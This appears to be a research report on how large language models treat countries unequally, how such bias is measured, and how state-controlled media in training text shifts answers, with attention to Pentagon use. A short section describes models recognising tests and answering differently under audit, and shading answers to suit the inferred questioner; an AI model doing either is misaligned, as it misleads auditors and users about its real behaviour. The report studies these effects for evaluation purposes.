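# Geopolitical and cultural bias in large language models and its consequences for security use

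## What the bias is and why defence organisations are exposed to it

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. A model has a geopolitical bias if it systematically treats states, their acts or their claims differently in ways the facts do not justify. Cultural bias is a model's tendency to treat the values, habits or knowledge of some societies as the default for all. Both matter particularly to armed forces, because many of their questions concern rival states and foreign societies, and because they have begun to give large numbers of staff access to commercial models.

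A test in *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) shows what geopolitical bias can look like. The researchers gave an invented report to Mistral-Small-3.2, a model from the French company Mistral. In the report, set in 2028, UN monitors document that Armenia's armed forces abducted about 3,500 children under 15 from Azerbaijani communities, forced them to fight and executed those who tried to escape. The researchers asked how international law classifies these acts, then swapped the two countries' names and asked again. Both answers opened in nearly the same words and listed war crimes. When Azerbaijan was the perpetrator, the answer also included a section on genocide and discussed ethnic persecution. The answer about Armenia did not mention genocide and put part of the conduct under the vaguer heading of "other inhumane acts".

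One pair of answers proves little about a model, because bias is by definition systematic and only a pattern over many cases can establish it. Abboud and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate strong unevenness, using a fixed rule that selected a pair near the 90th percentile of those in which the model engaged with both versions. Across the seven models they tested, 112 Armenia–Azerbaijan pairs favoured Armenia, 59 favoured Azerbaijan and 102 favoured neither. That lean towards Armenia is not robust. In a smaller sample, the share favouring Armenia, among pairs that favoured either side, fell from 63% to 44% when the researchers hid the country names from the language model that scored the answers.

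### How a model is made

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model works through text drawn mostly from the web and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the right token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. It also tends to describe things as its sources do. If most of the available text calls one army's operation an "invasion" and a similar operation by another army a "security operation", the base model will probably use the same terms.

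Post-training turns the base model into a chat model that follows instructions. People write example answers for the model to imitate. People or other models also rank alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The developer decides who writes and ranks the answers, what guidelines they follow and which requests the model should turn down. Any of these decisions can change how the model treats countries, even if it was made for unrelated reasons. Bladon and Bent (2026) compare base and chat models in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They note that tuning for helpfulness or refusals could shift national preferences as a side effect, and that developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether this has happened.

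The organisation that runs a finished model can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. The prompt does not change the model's weights, and the organisation can rewrite it in minutes. Bladon and Bent tested Qwen 2.5, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that it favoured China. A system prompt telling it to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved" weakened this preference but did not remove it. The user's question, its language and any attached documents come last and also affect the answer.

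A model can have a "preference" in the sense used here without having beliefs. In one of Bladon and Bent's scenarios, a military aircraft enters a neighbouring country's airspace, where interceptors shoot it down and kill the crew. The government that sent the aircraft blames a navigation error, while its neighbour calls the flight deliberate. The researchers asked which country acted more justifiably, A or B, and read the probability that the model assigned to each letter. They also reversed the order of the countries to cancel any tendency to pick a particular letter. If the same country gets the higher probability across many such scenarios, whichever part it plays, the model has a preference in this sense.

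### Errors, refusals and justified differences

Factual errors, such as misdating a ceasefire or placing a border town in the wrong country, are evidence of bias when they affect one side more often than the other. An answer can also be one-sided even if every sentence in it is true. Abboud and colleagues described the bombing of an apartment building to Qwen3.5-397B, a newer Alibaba model. The answer included a remark that Yemeni forces lack the capacity to drop 2,000-pound bombs when Yemen was the attacker, but no comparable remark when Saudi Arabia was. The legal conclusions were identical. The remark casts doubt on the report of the attack, and although it may well be accurate, as Abboud and colleagues accept, only someone who asks about a Yemeni attack would receive it.

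Models with similar overall refusal rates can differ in how evenly they treat countries. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused outright in 21% of its responses about countries in conflict or tension, and Qwen3.5-122B in 22%. But GPT-OSS-120B refused for only one of the two countries in 3.8% of the pairs, compared with 18% for the Qwen model. A model that refuses a question whichever country is the attacker may be unhelpful, but it treats the countries alike.

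The hardest distinction is between bias and differences that the facts justify. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so attributing the invasion to Russia is not bias. Questions about motive and wider responsibility are more open to dispute. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models with ten pairs of statements about the war, each with a pro-Russian and a pro-Ukrainian framing. One pair contrasts Russian concern about security with Russian ambition to dominate Ukraine as explanations for the invasion. The labels describe which side the statements favour, "not their factual status", so agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements shows a lean, but someone still has to judge whether the evidence supports it. Inconsistency is easier to fault, because the facts cannot explain why a model's account of the same invasion would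 change with the language of the question.

Abboud and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by inventing incidents set in the future. Some of it remains, because a real country's name still carries associations that make one version of a story more plausible than the other. When the researchers moved the scenarios to 2023, a year that the training text covers, the share of pairs in which Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries rose from 22.3% to 27.8%.

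### What "unjustifiably" leaves open

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) found no agreed definition of bias among states or among experts. Some experts use the word neutrally, for any skew in how a system performs. For example, a self-driving car trained on London data will perform better in London, which may be what its makers want. Others reserve the word for unfair treatment of groups of people. Blanchard and Bruun suggested that states build on their shared concern about fairness. They proposed defining bias in military AI as systemically skewed performance that leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class, and that may perpetuate or worsen harmful or discriminatory outcomes.

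The definition needs the word "unjustifiably" because the law of war itself obliges a targeting system to treat soldiers and civilians differently, and no armed force would want its software to treat an ally's aircraft and an enemy's alike. But the definition includes no standard for deciding which differences are justified, and it names no one to make that decision. In intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons, states have argued over whether bias can ever be wanted. Separating a system's purpose from its assessments resolves part of that argument. A ministry can legitimately want a planning tool that serves its own side, but it gains nothing if the tool misjudges what the other side has done or is likely to do.

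The definition also concerns people, and its examples of social characteristics do not include nationality. Cultural bias fits it fairly easily. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a decision-support system, which gathers information and suggests assessments or actions to the person who decides. If the system learned what protected civilian buildings look like from Western architecture, such as churches, it could fail to recognise civilian buildings elsewhere. Geopolitical bias fits the definition less directly, because a state is not a member of a disadvantaged group. The people at risk are the user who receives a skewed assessment and anyone affected by the resulting decision.

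### The problem of the baseline

Measuring bias means comparing a model's answers with those an unbiased model would give, and researchers have used different standards for what those answers would be. The simplest standard is equal treatment, which requires the answer to stay the same when the countries are swapped. Abboud and colleagues use this standard, and include pairs of fictional countries and of uncontested ones, such as France and Germany, to show how much the answers vary when no political conflict is involved.

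A test of equal treatment can miss a model that is equally wrong about everyone. International law provides a standard from outside the model. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark for military decisions by language models, uses the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Under the treaty rule it applies, a power station that serves both homes and an army is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. A model that recommended bombing the station without checking either condition, whoever owned it, would pass a test of equal treatment but fail one based on law. However, the law covers conduct better than motive or blame, and legal scholars have long criticised international criminal law for selective application, a pattern that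 a model could learn from the historical record.

Expert judgement can conflict with a test of equal treatment. Suppose that one of the countries in the airspace scenario has a long record of testing its neighbour's defences. An analyst would have good reason to doubt its claim of a navigation error, but no such reason to doubt the neighbour if the roles were reversed. That difference would count as bias under a test of equal treatment. Yet experts are also shaped by national institutions, and a panel from Washington might well mark the same answers differently from a panel from Beijing.

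Studies of cultural values often judge models against each public's own views instead. Bladon and Bent cite work by Durmus and colleagues (2023) and Tao and colleagues (2024) that compares models' answers with survey data from different societies. This standard makes sense for questions with no single correct answer, such as how much deference children owe their parents. In the airspace incident, it would probably reward a model for siding with the questioner's country.

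None of these standards suits every question. Equal treatment works best for invented incidents in which the names carry no relevant information. For real events, the standard should be evidence, and also law where the question concerns conduct in war. Percentages from studies with different baselines measure different things, even when they are all labelled "bias".

### The scale of military use

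The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has adopted large language models quickly. On 9 December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The department reported that the portal passed one million unique users within two months (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). In mid-June 2026, DefenseScoop reported 1.5 million users (*1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026), and later that month the department reported over 1.6 million (Department of War, 2026).

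Reports from September 2026 disagree about how many people have used the portal. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference on 22 September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. He said roughly 80,000 people in the department were using such tools when the administration took office. Harper (2026) reported those remarks in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher figure, which came from the Pentagon's top AI officer. If both officials counted users in the same way, the two numbers cannot both be current, because anyone who used the portal that week also counts towards the total who have ever used it. Mazol's figure is probably out of date, since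 *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had given nearly the same total on 2 July. By either figure, more than half of the workforce has used the portal.

At the end of August the department added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, to the Gemini model those users already had. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a push of AI deeper into everyday military work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three products are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. Anthropic's Claude was due to join them, but the company insisted on terms that would rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose and designated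 Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued the government over the designation, and the August expansion went ahead without Claude.

Much of the current work on the portal is paperwork, such as travel forms, where national bias hardly matters. But the portal's version of ChatGPT also supports planning and policy documents, and Mazol said that the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks and to special access programmes, its most tightly restricted work. Intelligence staff work on those networks, as do many users of the Maven Smart System, a separate platform for intelligence and targeting. Their questions tend to concern the countries that models treat least evenly. In tests by Abboud and colleagues, all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than uncontested or fictional ones, and the China–Taiwan and Russia–Ukraine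 pairs had the highest average scores for unequal treatment.

Pressure to use smaller models may add to the exposure. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the same September conference that computing capacity is short and that the department needs models of the right size for each task. Abboud and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in two product families, and in both the smaller one treated countries less evenly. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families, and one of the larger models looks more even-handed than it is because it often refused to answer for both countries. The comparison covered models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but not the government versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok that defence staff use. Any bias in those versions would have to be measured separately.

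## How unequal treatment of countries is measured

Researchers usually measure geopolitical bias by swapping the countries in a question and comparing the model's answers. They can compare the probabilities of two options or the full text of two replies. Another method compares a model's description of a country with that country's record. These methods need controls because answers also change for reasons unrelated to the countries, such as the order of the options or one extra word in the prompt.

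### A country-swap test step by step

A country-swap test starts with a fixed story that has blanks for two countries. In the airspace incident described earlier, call them X and Y, and let them be options A and B. The probabilities of the two letters give a score, the log-odds:

ln P(A) − ln P(B)

Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for option A, and −1 means the same odds for option B.

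Suppose that X is option A and gets a probability of 0.80, against 0.20 for Y. The score for X is ln 0.80 − ln 0.20 = +1.39, or odds of 4 to 1. The researcher then reverses the order of the options and changes nothing else. X is now option B and gets 0.40, against 0.60 for Y, so its score is ln 0.40 − ln 0.60 = −0.41. The preference for X is the mean of the two scores, +0.49, or about 1.6 to 1. Half the difference between the scores, 0.90, measures how much the model favours whichever country is option A. This order effect is larger than the preference for X. If the researcher had used only the original order, they would have reported odds of 4 to 1 for X, and with only the reverse order they would have reported a preference for Y.

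The mean may still reflect X's role in the story, since a model might favor whichever country's airspace the aircraft entered. The researcher therefore also swaps the countries' names in the story and averages again. If X scores +0.49 as the defender and −0.49 as the intruder, the average is zero, because the model's preference depends on the countries' roles rather than their names. Bladon and Bent wrote two variants of each type of scenario, so that the country named first is the aggressor in one and the defender in the other.

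Asking the opposite question provides a further check. If a model really prefers country X to country Y, it should pick X when asked which acted more justifiably and Y when asked which acted less justifiably. In one run of Bladon and Bent's test, Qwen 2.5 scored +3.09 for China on the "more" question and −3.11 on the "less" question, as expected from a real preference. In the base model of DeepSeek-LLM 7B, the two scores rose and fell together across scenarios, with a correlation of +0.91. That model was reacting to wording or position, so the researchers excluded it. They also based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the score usually changed sign between the two questions. This filter could favour scenarios that happen to give tidy results, but a looser version that kept 75 scenarios gave effects in the same direction.

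A difference between countries can also arise by chance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) checks for this with a permutation test, which randomly reassigns the country labels among otherwise identical prompts 10,000 times. If random labels rarely produce differences as large as the observed ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A score that passes these checks shows that the countries' names affect the model's choice in those scenarios. It does not show why they do or what a user would read in a written assessment.

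### Comparing whole answers

Poli-Bias, a test that Abboud and colleagues published in August 2026, compares a model's written answers to pairs of prompts in which the countries are swapped. The researchers made 800 pairs for each of seven models from 61 scenario templates, which cover genocide, aggression, war crimes, crimes against humanity and violations of maritime law. For each prompt, the model must classify the act legally, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the attacker or argue the victim's case.

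A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scores the inconsistency between the two answers on five dimensions: framing (loaded or neutral wording), severity (how serious the harm appears), argumentation (the depth of the reasoning for each side), normative reasoning (the legal standards applied) and attribution (whom the answer holds responsible). Each dimension is scored from 0, for no inconsistency, to 3, for a difference as large as opposite legal conclusions on identical facts, so a pair can score up to 15. The judge scores every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the researchers average the two totals.

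Half of the 32 country pairs are contested. Eight of these pairs have fought recently and eight are in political tension. The other half are controls, made up of eight uncontested pairs and eight fictional ones, such as Estrygon and Barataria.

Because two long answers always differ somewhat, the researchers also ran a check that left the countries in place and only added "Please" to the opening line, "Consider the following scenario". On contested scenarios, this produced an average inconsistency of 2.54 points, compared with 3.78 when the countries were swapped, so about two thirds of the raw score would have appeared without a swap. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for contested pairs and 0.57 for controls.

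The table below shows each model's average scores. The last two columns leave out pairs in which either answer refused the task or rejected the premise, for example by calling the events factually wrong.

| Model | Contested pairs | Control pairs | Difference | Contested, no refusals | Contested, no rejected premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.98 | 2.83 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 2.97 | 2.95 |
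| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 3.78 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 3.79 | 3.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 4.56 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 3.56 | 3.27 |

The differences between contested and control pairs are all unlikely to be due to chance, but they vary considerably in size. Gemma's difference of 0.50 equals one extra minor inconsistency in every two pairs, while Qwen3.5-122B's is four times as large. GPT-OSS-20B scores high on contested pairs mainly because it is inconsistent about all countries.

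The extra inconsistency was mostly in wording. Framing scores rose by an average of 0.31 points from controls to contested pairs, compared with 0.25 for attribution and 0.24 for severity. Framing had the largest increase of any dimension in six of the seven models. Argumentation had the highest scores of all, but they were nearly as high for the controls.

Much of the disparity in the two Qwen models arises because they analyze one country but refuse the request or reject its premise for the other. Such one-sided responses explain little of the disparity in the other models. Without refusals, the score of Qwen3.5-122B falls from 4.96 to 3.56, and without rejected premises it falls to 3.27, while the scores of Gemma and Mistral barely change. Pairs with one-sided responses averaged 8.6 points, so a modest number of them can raise a model's average considerably.

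Poli-Bias can locate a disparity in wording, blame or refusal and show that it exceeds ordinary inconsistency. It covers only single questions in English, so it provides little evidence of how a disparity would develop over a long exchange.

### One model, three tests

Choi, Choi and colleagues, in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, a 2026 AAAI paper, measured models against the record of the UN Security Council. They argue that equal treatment is an unrealistic standard for states, because some really do veto certain kinds of resolution more often. They define bias as a gap between how a country actually behaves and how the model portrays it. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 on the council's five permanent members. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

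In the direct-question test, the models had to name the more irresponsible of two permanent members, either in general or in a specific function such as settling disputes. In the association test, they ranked all five permanent members by relevance to 41 keywords, such as "chemical weapons", and explained the ranking. A high rank counted in a country's favour if the explanation was positive and against it if negative. In the vote simulation, each model played a country's representative and voted on 66 draft resolutions that the council had failed to adopt between 2013 and 2024. Adopted resolutions were unsuitable because a permanent member's vote against a resolution blocks it, so none of the five had voted against them.

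The direction of the bias changed between tests of the same models. On direct questions, the United States ranked first or second for irresponsibility in 32 of 44 combinations of model and question type, but in the association test its score was positive in 26 of 28 combinations of model and topic. Qwen 2.5 treated China negatively in both tests, yet as China's representative it voted for more drafts than China had. The numbers below compare the simulated votes in favour, averaged over three runs, with the actual record.

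| Country | Actual votes in favour | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 49.3 | 56.3 | 57 | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 60 | 63.3 | 57.7 | 61 |
| France | 40 | 61.3 | 64 | 59 | 62 |
| Russia | 32 | 3 | 32.3 | 9 | 37 |
| China | 33 | 7.3 | 47.7 | 29 | 43 |

Choi and colleagues interpret extra votes in favour as a positive bias. This is debatable, because supporting a draft resolution is not inherently good, and a model that underestimates American vetoes may simply be bad at predicting votes. GPT-4o-mini's votes as Russia are harder to attribute to poor prediction alone. The model opposed 63 of the 66 drafts when voting as Russia, which actually opposed 32, but it voted in favour much too often as each Western member. A general tendency to agree or to object cannot produce both errors. An analyst who used this model to anticipate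 Russian votes would have expected opposition almost every time.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the direct questions and the association tests, unlike the vote simulation, have no factual answer key. These tests can reveal a persistent skew but cannot show that a particular answer is wrong. The changes of direction between tests need not be contradictions. A model can associate the United States with human rights and also call it irresponsible for acting unilaterally, since people have written plenty of text making each point. No single score can therefore represent a model's attitude to a country. Choi and colleagues conclude that a bias test should match the model's intended task.

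### Forced choices, free answers and refusals

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but the format can distort them. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) warns that models tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and notes that open text is closer to how people use assistants. Research on the size of the distortion is inconsistent. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies of cultural values and opinions in which one team found stronger effects without fixed options, while another found similar results in both formats. In a spot check of GPT-4, five of six open-text answers were balanced.

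Scores based on probabilities, unlike other scores, can hide how unlikely the model was to answer with either letter. A score of +1.39 can come from probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, but also from 0.004 and 0.001, in which case the model was about to write something other than a letter. Bladon and Bent therefore report the combined probability of the two letters. GLM 4, a chat model from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave the letters almost no probability because it starts its answers with a line break, although the result looked like a refusal. When the researchers supplied the line break, the letters received more than 90% of the probability.

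Bladon and Bent also let the models give a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing. For six of the seven models, the preference had the same sign as in the forced choice. The results for Qwen 2.5 show how much the method of counting can matter. It tended to choose whichever country was option B and write a justification to match, so its choices for and against China cancelled out almost exactly. The probabilities behind those choices still leaned towards China, at +0.84 compared with +2.91 in the forced choice, so counting only the letters would have missed the preference. A user who read only the written answers would have noticed the effect of order far more than any preference for China.

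Another design lets the model answer freely, then uses a second prompt to extract its choice. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) uses this design to compare the perceived ideology of government agencies, and allows "tie" as a result. The tie option avoids forcing a preference where the model has none, but the method still reduces a whole answer to one word.

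Refusals create a similar problem. Choi and colleagues count a neutral reply to a direct question as a sign of robustness, and GPT-4o-mini did best by that measure. But it also had the widest spread of scores in the association test and divided the Western members from Russia and China most sharply in the votes. Declining to name the more irresponsible country is therefore weak evidence of even-handedness. However, leaving refusals out of the data hides cases in which a model refuses for only one country. Reporting scores with and without refusals, as Abboud and colleagues do, lets readers see both effects.

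### Models that recognise a test

A test result is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model recognises the test and answers differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

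Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they behave differently in one. Some evidence suggests that models also register the difference without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity distinguishes test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it examined. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing the internal signals linked to test awareness altered safety-related behaviour. Whether the same happens with country bias is a separate question. If it does, a model could appear more even-handed in an audit than it is when an analyst uses it.

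Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard questionnaires on American politics. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models' answers leaned left by default. When the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans' fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. The answers changed much less when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

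These results concern domestic politics, and the effect may be weaker for international conflicts. Abboud and colleagues varied the user's stated nationality and found only a small net tendency to favour the user's country, which was statistically significant in one of seven models. Even so, an audit with one anonymous questioner shows only how a model answers that questioner, so an armed force would need to repeat it with prompts like those its own staff would write.

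### Models as judges

Model judges can score thousands of long answers cheaply, but their standards differ, so comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had judges from three developers grade the same pairs of passages arguing for and against positions on social and political topics. One judge rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and another rated 97.2% even-handed, although the judges agreed on which topics were worst. Abboud and colleagues added a second judge, GLM-4.7, which scored every model 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude had on contested pairs but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

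A model used as a judge can also be biased. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agreed less overall with statements when told that the writer was "a person from China". *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges comparing answers in two languages favour the answer in the more widely used language, which is a particular risk for multilingual tests.

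Abboud and colleagues checked for such leanings by replacing country names, leaders, capitals and other clues with neutral labels before the judge saw the answers. Inconsistency hardly changed. After allowing for the effect of the labels themselves, hiding the countries lowered Claude's scores for contested pairs by 0.20 points out of 15.

The direction of the bias was less stable, as with the lean towards Armenia described earlier. When the judge could see the country names, it judged the answers to favour Israel in 78% of the pairs that favoured either side, and the United States in 79%. When labels hid the names, these shares fell to 50% and 54%, while Ukraine's fell only from 82% to 72%. The judge may have been biased, or the names may have let it apply relevant knowledge, and the study cannot show which. Poli-Bias is therefore better evidence that models treat countries unequally than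 of which countries benefit.

As a small independent check, two master's students scored 50 pairs without seeing the model judges' verdicts. Half of the pairs were those on which the two judges had disagreed most, and the other half were drawn at random. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the students' agreement with each other was 0.75, and Claude's agreement with them was 0.50. On the random half alone, the figures were 0.81 and 0.69. The students specialised in language technology, so their agreement does not show that a lawyer or a regional expert would have seen the same inconsistencies.

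### When a swap changes more than a name

Swapping country names in a test can turn a plausible statement into an absurd one, because real countries have records. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected opposing national positions on 109 historical events and asked four models which position was correct, first without country labels, then with the correct labels, and then with the labels swapped. For disputes between the United States and China, swapping the correct labels raised the share of answers calling both positions wrong from 7% to 43% for GPT-4o-mini and from zero to 67% for Qwen 2.5. A defence of American sanctions on China makes little sense as a Chinese position, so a model may be right to reject it. The method shows that labels affect the models' answers, but it cannot separate a preference for a country from a reaction to a false attribution.

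Some of the disparity measured by Poli-Bias comes from models doubting one version of a story more than the other, even though the events are invented and set in the future. When Abboud and colleagues told the models to assume that all the stated facts were accurate, the inconsistency score fell by 1.08 points for Qwen3.5-122B and 0.58 for Qwen3.5-397B. Moving the events back to 2023 raised the score of Qwen3.5-397B by 1.19 points. Users still receive unequal answers, but the cause may be a misplaced fact-check rather than a preference.

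Swapping countries can also change two relevant things at once. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, changes the user's country and the target's country together in its main comparisons, so those comparisons cannot show which one affects the model's response.

The name of a fictional country can suggest a record that the country doesn't have. In Bladon and Bent's test, Qwen 2.5 favoured the invented "Zhaodong" (+0.88) and disfavoured "Bretherland" (−1.03). Poli-Bias included Aurelia and Ferrum among its fictional controls, and 76% of the pairs that favoured either side favoured Aurelia. Such tests can show that the sound of a name affects a model, but to measure how the model treats an actual state, researchers have to use real names, with all their associations.

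## How training text carries national viewpoints into a model

Governments write or control part of the text that models learn from. The fullest evidence that this affects models' answers comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026). Its six studies trace state-approved wording from Chinese newspapers into training data, then look for its effects in the answers of commercial models. Pro-Russian websites may also be deliberately filling the web with text for models to absorb. The evidence for this is weaker, and most of it concerns pages that chatbots find by live search rather than text that models learned in training.

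### From web page to model

Many developers start from Common Crawl, an archive that by February 2024 held text from over 250 billion web pages. Each month its software takes a partly random sample of addresses from a much larger database and copies the pages. Other organisations then clean the text, remove duplicates and sort the rest by language. One result is CulturaX, an open dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages. A phrase that appears on thousands of pages in such a dataset can change a model's weights thousands of times. The model may later reproduce the phrase, or the view behind it, without indicating who first wrote it.

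English is by far the most common language on the web. In June 2026, 49.7% of the websites whose language W3Techs (2026), a web survey service, could identify were in English, compared with 6.1% in Spanish and 6.0% in German. Common Crawl's pages are also spread very unevenly across languages. In one of its 2026 collections, 122 languages each made up less than 0.1% of pages, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*. The title's speaker count is rough because the compilation has estimates for only seven of the languages. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and since December 2024 it has invited speakers of other languages to submit web addresses.

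The share of Chinese in a model's training text depends heavily on which web pages the developer collects. The language observatory OBDILCI estimates that Chinese makes up 19% of all web pages but less than 3% of those on the million most visited sites.

When a language has little text in the training corpus, a single publisher can supply much of it. If a government puts 50,000 pages online, they make up 0.05% of the corpus in a language with 100 million pages, but 10% in a language with 500,000, and probably a larger share of the pages about politics. The effect should be strongest if few people outside the country write in the language, because foreign newspapers then add little to balance the official account. State outlets also tend to make their articles free, while many independent ones charge for access or try to keep AI companies from using their work.

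### Chinese state media in the training data

Waight and colleagues chose China partly because researchers can trace some of its official wording. They use "state-coordinated media" for news text that the state has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it. Their collection included 530,694 articles, published in both party and commercial newspapers, that an earlier project had linked to government scripts. The other 198,872 articles came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

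In the first study, the researchers searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for five-word sequences shared with these articles. They counted an article and a document as a match when the overlap was large enough to suggest copying. To check the threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. Just above the threshold, one saw copying in 85.6% of the pairs and the other in 94.8%.

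About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied wording. Most matches were not complete reprints, and many were pages that combined several items or used the same official phrases about a different event.

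*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's article for Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common than Chinese-language Wikipedia in a typical training set. That ratio compares copies of state-produced news from anywhere on the web with only the pages hosted by Wikipedia. When the researchers searched for text overlapping with Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

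Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in the models' output. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated text from other Chinese web text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the general Chinese web. A further check suggested that the state phrases were not simply easier to guess. The models had probably been trained on this text, although that alone does not show that it changed their answers to political questions.

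### From training text to answers

The third study tested for such a change directly. The researchers took Llama 2 13b, an open model from Meta whose original training text included little Chinese, and trained one copy further on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on general Chinese web pages. They saved each copy at regular intervals and trained every saved version on the same English instructions so that it could answer questions. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model trained only on the instructions.

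After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The unscripted news and the general web pages also made answers more favourable, but by less, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The scripted articles had a larger effect than other state-controlled news, which suggests that the scripting adds to it.

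After training on 64,000 documents, the copies gave clearly different answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, both the original model and the copy trained on general web pages answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is "a democratic country". The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and in Chinese written with traditional characters, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

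The effect may be smaller in commercial models than in this experiment. Text tends to influence a model more when it comes late in training, and the experiment added the state media after all the original training data. In a commercial model's training data, such articles would normally be mixed with a vast amount of other text. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they present it as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, not as an estimate of the effect's size in ChatGPT or Claude.

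If commercial models learned from state media in the same way, they should answer questions about China more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from which language. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

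The same pattern appeared in other models when language models judged the answers, and it was stronger in the larger ones. Chinese prompts produced answers more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For several models, Chinese prompts also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. A general tendency to write more positively in Chinese would not explain that difference.

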